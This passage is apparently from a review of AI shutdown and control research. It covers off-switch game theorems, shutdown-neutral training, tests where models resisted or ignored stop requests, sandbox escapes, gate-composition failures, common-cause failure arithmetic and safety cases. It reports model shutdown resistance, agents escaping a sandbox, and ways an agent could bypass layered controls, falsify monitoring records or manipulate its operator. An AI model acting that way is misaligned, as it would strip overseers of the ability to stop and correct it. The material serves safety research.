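| Defer to a perfect overseer | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Defer to an overseer who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 7 − 10*e* |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect overseer is never worse for an agent than the alternatives, because such an overseer allows good actions and stops bad ones. Deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

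If the overseer errs with probability *e*, deferring beats acting only when 7 − 10*e* is greater than 4, so *e* must be below 0.3, the agent's own estimate of the chance that the action is bad. The threshold also equals this estimate when the agent is more confident, so an agent that is 99% sure an action is good will defer only to an overseer who errs less than 1% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for overseers who make mistakes. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

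Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the overseer is to allow the action as its value rises, and *C* is the event that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. Uncertainty (σ²) favours deferring, while a strong opinion (a large |μ|) combined with frequent overruling favours ignoring the overseer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution as typically unrealistic and shows that whether to defer depends on only five statistics of the agent's beliefs and the overseer's errors.

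An agent is sometimes right to ignore an unreliable overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a wrongly confident agent will also ignore a competent adult, just when people most need the switch. Designers can't solve this by making every agent very uncertain, because unnecessary uncertainty makes an agent less useful, especially when it has many options.

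Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist people who tried to stop it from drugging anyone, because it is uncertain only about the facts and does not doubt the mistaken instruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their model makes the overseer the agent's only source of information. An agent with other sources might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

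Later versions change the assumptions. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study people with limited rationality and find that the agent still leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person values. *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers tasks with many steps. Its agent's incentive to defer comes from rewards it learns instead of built-in uncertainty, so the result depends on the agent learning the right rewards.

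### Making obedience outweigh the task

An agent could obey every stop command and still keep its user from giving one, for example by hiding a fraudulent payment. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) addresses this with a property called *shutdown instructability*, which requires the agent to follow the user's shutdown instructions without inappropriately influencing the user. They prove that an agent with this property shuts down when appropriate, preserves the user's autonomy and avoids harming the user.

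Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes making an agent corrigible by giving it five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that the first four, which cover safety, always outweigh the task score. For example, if the agent can earn at most 1 point for the task and loses 10 points for ignoring a stop command, succeeding at the task can't make up for ignoring the command.

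Nayebi proves that this works in a version of the off-switch game with many steps and hidden information. If the agent learns the scores with small errors, the probability of a violation stays below a calculable bound. It is difficult to show that the errors are small, because an agent could score familiar situations accurately and still misjudge whether an unusual message counts as a stop command. Nayebi also proves that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will stay corrigible after an attacker has modified it, although this can be checked over a limited number of steps.

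### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Elliott Thornley proposes entirely removing the agent's preference for continuing to operate. He starts from a theorem, which Thorstad explains, about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares about the results of its actions but not about whether it interfered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press to the one it expects after a press, and will cause a press if its preference is reversed.

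To avoid both outcomes, Thornley wants agents that have preferences only between *trajectories* of the same length. A trajectory is the complete sequence of an agent's actions and the situations they lead to. The invoice agent would prefer processing 40 invoices by five o'clock to processing 30 by then, but would have no preference between a run that ends at noon and one that ends at five. Having no preference differs from valuing the two runs equally, because an agent that valued them equally would prefer the later ending if it allowed even one extra invoice. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that an agent with no preferences between trajectories of different lengths won't spend resources to change how long it runs, and so plausibly won't spend them on resisting shutdown.

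To train agents this way, the researchers reduce the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. This pushes it to vary the length while still doing as well as possible within each one. They measure the results with two formulas:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(*l*) × (average score at length *l* ÷ best possible average score at length *l*)

Pr(*l*) is the probability that a run has length *l*, and both sums cover all the possible lengths.

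Suppose the invoice agent can delay its shutdown from noon until five without giving anything up. It processes 10 invoices by noon or 40 by five, the most possible in each case. If it delays half the time, it scores 1 on both usefulness and neutrality, the highest scores possible with two run lengths. But it processes only 25 invoices on average, while an agent that always delays processes 40. Thorstad objects that this loss has no upper limit, because the agent keeps choosing at random however much it could achieve by running longer. An operator might accept the loss for the sake of control and extend the run whenever the extra work is worth having. It is more worrying that the trained agent still delays shutdown half the time when it gives up nothing by doing so.

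Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents in *gridworlds*, small game boards where an agent moves from square to square. The agents became both neutral and useful. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the training to neural-network agents and language models. They report in a LessWrong post of the same name that their gridworld agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm.

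They also gave the language models an unfamiliar test in which a model could pay to influence when shutdown happened:

| Measure | Qwen, before and after training | Llama, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice | 0.59, 0.01 | 0.53, 0.00 |

The training's large effect on unfamiliar prompts is encouraging. But the models still gave something up to influence the length about a quarter of the time, whereas the theory predicts that an agent without preferences between lengths would never do so.

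### Shutdown tests on language models

Thorstad summarises a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether language models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, they learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

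The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

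Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let the script stop them. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt included instructions on how to proceed with the shutdown. It also disappeared when the prompt included a statement that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable one. If the models had been trying to survive, that statement should have made them resist more.

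Ambiguity therefore seems a better explanation than self-preservation for most of the models. It is a weaker explanation for Grok 4, which kept resisting after the researchers clarified the instruction. Either way, a stop command that works only with careful wording is unreliable, because an operator in an emergency may not word it carefully.

The closest work on 2026 models is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of coding agents and checked whether the model agreed to stop, objected or carried on working. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the operator. The study tested seven models on 50 sessions from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each session, for a total of 63,000 tests. It isn't a direct replication, because the models had no shutdown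 mechanism to interfere with.

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repair tasks), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions). GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests on each.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature check. In another, they hid stop requests in files and query results, where a model should ignore them. The Terminal-Bench results show how much the models' behaviour depends on knowing who sent a request:

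| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

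Without the signature check, a model that readily obeys its operator also tends to obey strangers. Fable 5 rarely obeyed hidden requests, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check, it obeyed every genuine request on this benchmark. An operator who sends stop commands as text should therefore sign them and give the agent a way to verify the signature.

In the developers' sessions, 61% of failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. A separate model classified the explanations and found that in 26% of all failures in these sessions, the model had put the task first. In 14% of failures on the repair tasks, the model said the work was nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its token budget, which included an order to stop, as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These explanations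 may not be the real causes, but they suggest that the models were trying to complete their tasks rather than to survive.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models rated how much the transcripts looked like evaluations. The SWE-chat tests, which were built from developers' sessions, scored 0.79 on average, about the same as transcripts of real use (0.81) and lower than the two benchmarks (0.95 and 0.98). But Biyani and colleagues note that an agent could pass every test by manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop. They also tested only goals given in prompts, so the results don't show how a model would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal during training.

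### Whether training produces the assumed preferences

The theorems about utility indifference, deference and trajectory length all assume an agent with specified preferences. Developers can't write such preferences into a language model. Instead, they reward behaviour in training examples, and many sets of preferences could produce the same behaviour on those examples.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) shows that training can leave an agent likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. In this situation, the agent can shut down or move to other states, and neither shutdown nor those states appeared in training. A *reward function* assigns points to states. For any reward function under which shutting down is best, swapping the points for shutdown with those for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a new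 function that fits the training examples equally well. Under the new function, a sufficiently patient agent would avoid shutdown. If there are nine such states and every reward function that fits the training examples is equally likely, at most one in ten of these functions leads the agent to shut down.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that these functions are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one. It could generalise in the same way from stop requests in training. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that one can infer little about what an agent will do from what it would do under most rearrangements of its values.

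Thorstad also questions Thornley's assumption that the agent cares only about results. A request to stop is evidence that something may be wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes may object to ignoring the request, whatever the results. Such an agent could accept shutdown without the unusual preferences Thornley proposes.

This seems a fair criticism of the claim that trained agents will resist by default, but it doesn't show that they will accept shutdown. Thorstad's more optimistic account also depends on what training produces, and judging by the tests, models generalise unevenly. Qwen failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on software repair tasks and 11.7% of those on command-line tasks. In the developers' sessions, it failed to comply in 6.1% of tests overall, but in 18.2% of those where it was simply told to stop.

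To turn one of these theorems into a guarantee, a developer would have to show that the trained model has the required preferences in every situation the threat model allows, including when an attacker controls part of its input. Nobody has a method for proving this about a large language model.

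## How the layers combine and fail together

Nobody can prove that a model will accept a stop command, and every external control has gaps, so operators usually rely on several layers of control at once. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring while it trains a model, then more on the model's alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access. If one layer fails, the others are meant to prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm.

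However, two controls that each work correctly can fail when combined. Suppose the invoice assistant's operator runs two copies of the payment gate to handle more requests, and each copy keeps its own totals. Each copy enforces the €1,000 daily cap on the payments it handles, but one account can still receive €2,000 in a day.

Two controls can also check different descriptions of the same action. If the user approves "€400 to the plumber" and the gate checks only the amount and the account number, neither check will detect that the account belongs to somebody else. Both controls may also omit the same check, for example if the gate's developer assumes that the mail proxy verifies recipients while the proxy's developer assumes that the gate has already done so.

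### When one gate changes what another approved

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studies gates that can correct an action as well as allow or refuse it. Its example is an agent that orders stock and is controlled by three gates. An authority gate limits who may order and the value of each order. A resource gate enforces budgets for cost and carbon emissions. An evidence gate checks the data behind the order and can replace a suspect price with one it accepted earlier.

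Gates are easy to combine if none of them changes the action. The strictest answer applies, the order of the checks doesn't matter, and an extra gate never lets more through. Adding up scores is riskier. If three gates each score an action from 0 to 1 and it needs a total of 2, two full scores let it pass even if the third gate refuses it with a 0. Requiring a total of 2.5 prevents this.

A correction by one gate can also invalidate another gate's approval. In one simulated order, the goods were worth 31.06 at the recorded price and the authority gate's limit was 35.54. The evidence gate replaced the price, which raised the value to 40.02. If all three gates had checked the original order at the same time, the authority gate would have approved an order that exceeded its limit once corrected.

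Besanson calls this *remediation-induced control coupling*. Write *ρᵢ*(*a*) for the action *a* after gate *i* has corrected it, and *Gⱼ*(*a*) for gate *j*'s answer. The two gates are coupled if, for some action that can occur,

*Gⱼ*(*a*) ≠ *Gⱼ*(*ρᵢ*(*a*))

The remedy is to make the corrections first, recompute everything that depends on them, and then have every gate check the final action. Besanson argues that the executed action then satisfies every gate, under seven assumptions:

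- The gates are deterministic.
- The number of corrections is limited.
- Repeating a correction changes nothing.
- The replacement data is itself acceptable.
- The program recomputes every derived value.
- Every gate checks the final version.
- Nothing changes a gate's state between the final check and the action.

In a simulated run of 10,164 decisions, checking only the original orders let through 239 that broke a rule. Rechecking the corrected orders let through none in any of 30 runs. Besanson deliberately set the limits between the original and corrected values, so the test shows that the failure can happen but does not measure how often it would. The simulation used artificial data errors and no language model.

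#### Corrections in the wrong order

The resource gate can also correct an order by reducing the quantity to fit the budget. Suppose the agent orders 100 units at a recorded price of €8, the true price is €12, and the budget is €1,000. If the evidence gate acts first, it corrects the price, which raises the cost to €1,200, and the resource gate then cuts the order to 83 units for €996. If the resource gate acts first, it calculates a cost of €800 and cuts nothing. The evidence gate then corrects the price, which raises the cost to €1,200, and a final check can only refuse the order.

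Besanson tried both sequences on 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets and got different results for 86 of them. The operator therefore has to choose the sequence deliberately and record it as part of the policy. With three or more kinds of correction, one may undo or reactivate another, and Besanson leaves open whether the process would always end.

#### Errors that become trusted data

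The evidence gate takes its replacement prices from data it has already accepted, so an error it misses can spread to later orders. In simulated daily ordering, this produced an average of 14.7 bad replacements per run. Requiring three consistent values in a row before relying on any of them cut the average to 0.2. An invoice gate that "corrected" account numbers from earlier invoices would have the same weakness, because a single accepted forgery could redirect later payments.

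Combining the gates also didn't help them detect anything new. All three missed prices that were wrong but plausible, so the whole system missed them too.

### Assumptions that fit together

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a method for checking whether separate controls work together. For each layer, the designer writes down the assumptions about the rest of the system and what the layer guarantees if they hold. Every assumption must then follow from another layer's guarantee or from something the operator has checked independently.

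For the email and payments assistant, the list might look like this:

| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent can't exploit the software that isolates it | All the assistant's traffic goes to the proxy |
| Proxy | All the assistant's traffic reaches it, and the assistant has no passwords of its own | No email or payment leaves without the gate's permission |
| Gate | No email or payment leaves without its permission, its clock and revocation records are correct, and the bank charges the amount it approved | The daily cap holds, and nothing leaves after the user revokes access |

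The sandbox guarantees the proxy's first assumption, and the proxy guarantees the gate's. The operator still has to check the remaining assumptions, such as that the clock is correct and that there are no stray passwords. Proof-Carrying Contracts uses a similar chain when it relies on a payment provider to keep charges within the approved limit.

Each guarantee has to be at least as strong as the assumption it supports. If the sandbox sends all *web* traffic to the proxy but the proxy's designer assumed it would send *all* traffic, name lookups can bypass the proxy. The assistant could then send data out through those lookups even though each layer meets its own specification.

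Sometimes two layers depend on each other. For example, a firewall may force all traffic through the gate, while the gate blocks commands that would change the firewall. This circular dependence can be sound. If both work at the start, and each keeps working for one more step as long as the other has worked so far, then neither can be the first to fail. The argument fails if a single action can disable both, such as exploiting a bug in a kernel they share.

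### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose two layers each fail to stop 1% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of dangerous actions, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both. This cause accounts for 0.1% of dangerous actions. Each layer also fails separately 0.9% of the time, so the chance that both fail is about

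0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

This is almost eleven times the figure for independent layers. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction β and use this calculation for backup equipment in places such as nuclear plants. If each layer fails with probability *p*, the general formula is

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

A third layer with the same shared cause of failure would reduce the risk only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Halving the shared failures would reduce it to about 0.06%. Operators may therefore gain more by separating their existing layers than by adding new ones.

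β is hard to estimate for agents because there are few records of failures. Without any information about shared causes, the only safe upper limit on the rate at which both layers fail together is 1%, the failure rate of a single layer. The arithmetic also suits mistaken agents better than adversarial ones, because an adversarial agent would look for a weakness that defeats both layers rather than encounter weaknesses at random.

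Several shared causes are common in practice:

- **One kernel.** Airlock removes this shared cause by giving the agent's supervisor its own virtual machine.
- **One credential store.** If the store holds both the mailbox password and the key for changing the gate's rules, a thief gets past two layers at once.
- **One administrator.** Somebody who takes over or deceives that person can weaken every control the person manages.
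- **One untested belief about the network.** If the firewall rules, the choice of credentials and the response plan all assume that a package server can't reach the internet, they can all fail together.

OpenAI's July incident involved a shared service, a shared credential and a false belief about isolation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company then removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced *standing privileges*, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them.

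Monitoring may still work after a sandbox has failed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity through its newer monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it ran this test, so the result is weaker evidence that the system would catch unfamiliar attacks.

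The monitoring system itself has several layers. Probes examine the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool calls, and investigative agents read the full transcript. The reviewers and investigators need an accurate record of the monitored agent's actions, so an agent that could falsify that record might deceive both.

### Red Hat's comparison of two layers

In July 2026, Red Hat tested whether two kinds of sandbox work better together. It ran the same coding agent in three configurations and tried two attacks on each. One attack sent private data to an outside server, and the other exploited a kernel bug to affect other containers on the same machine. The policy layer was Nvidia's OpenShell, which limits which network destinations and files the agent can access.

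| Protection | Data theft | Kernel escape |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell only | Blocked | Succeeded |
| MicroVM only | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

The microVM had no rule about where data could go, and OpenShell depended on the kernel that the attack exploited. Red Hat checked the escape by starting a fresh container on the same host and seeing whether the attack had changed a file there.

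Red Hat sells the microVM product, so it has an interest in showing that customers need both. For each layer, it also chose an attack that the layer wasn't designed to stop, so the result was fairly predictable. In the data theft test, it ran the harmful command directly instead of through a language model. This was a reasonable way to test the sandbox, but it doesn't show how often an agent would follow such an instruction.

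Even with both protections, only one layer could stop each attack. If the operator had mistakenly allowed the attacker's server, the microVM would still have let the data out. Each attack's chance of success is therefore roughly the failure rate of the layer that stops it, and multiplying the two layers' failure rates would greatly underestimate it.

Red Hat also didn't test the attacks in combination. It points out that a kernel exploit could corrupt any security tool that shares the agent's kernel. In the combined setup, OpenShell ran inside the microVM, so an agent that took over the guest kernel might disable the network policy and send data out without escaping to the host. To prevent this, the operator could enforce the network policy outside the microVM.

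### Safety cases

An operator who uses many layers needs a way to show that together they are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

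The argument starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the invoice assistant, the main claim could be that no account receives more than €1,000 a day. It depends on three others:

1. Every payment passes through the gate. The evidence could be a map of all network routes and a record of failed attempts to get around the gate.
2. The gate adds up payments correctly. The evidence could be a proof of the rule and tests of the running code.
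3. The bank charges what the gate approved. The evidence could be the bank's contract and a comparison with past statements.

A proof can therefore be part of a safety case without covering the whole argument. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It says a safety case should still give a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe.

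#### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation covering alignment training, containment and monitoring before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI models hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

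OpenAI wants developers to test containment by using versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandbox, the research systems around it and the outer network boundary. They should also attack every service the model could reach, including an offline copy of the web. Agents' transcripts should go into storage that nobody can alter, and a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

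Passing these tests would not be enough, because a model usually becomes more capable as training continues, and a sandbox that contained an early version may not contain a later one. The case should also include attacks that start with one layer already broken and a list of everything the layers share. It should also include proof that the automatic pause works, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September.

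#### Developers judging their own arguments

OpenAI proposes several internal checks, according to 卜's Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for flaws in the case for a training run and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new flaw might invalidate the case, OpenAI should immediately start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

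These checks should catch some mistakes, but the people with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model. They may face the same commercial pressure or share the same false belief about the network. In that case, several reviewers could all miss the same mistake, just as several layers can fail from a common cause.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose initial work will complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish findings based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently.

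In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. He wrote earlier, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the safety-case proposal might not be enough but would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

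OpenAI has since proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability threshold. It did not specify who would enforce this. It suggested basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It published figures for its own models, but these come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.
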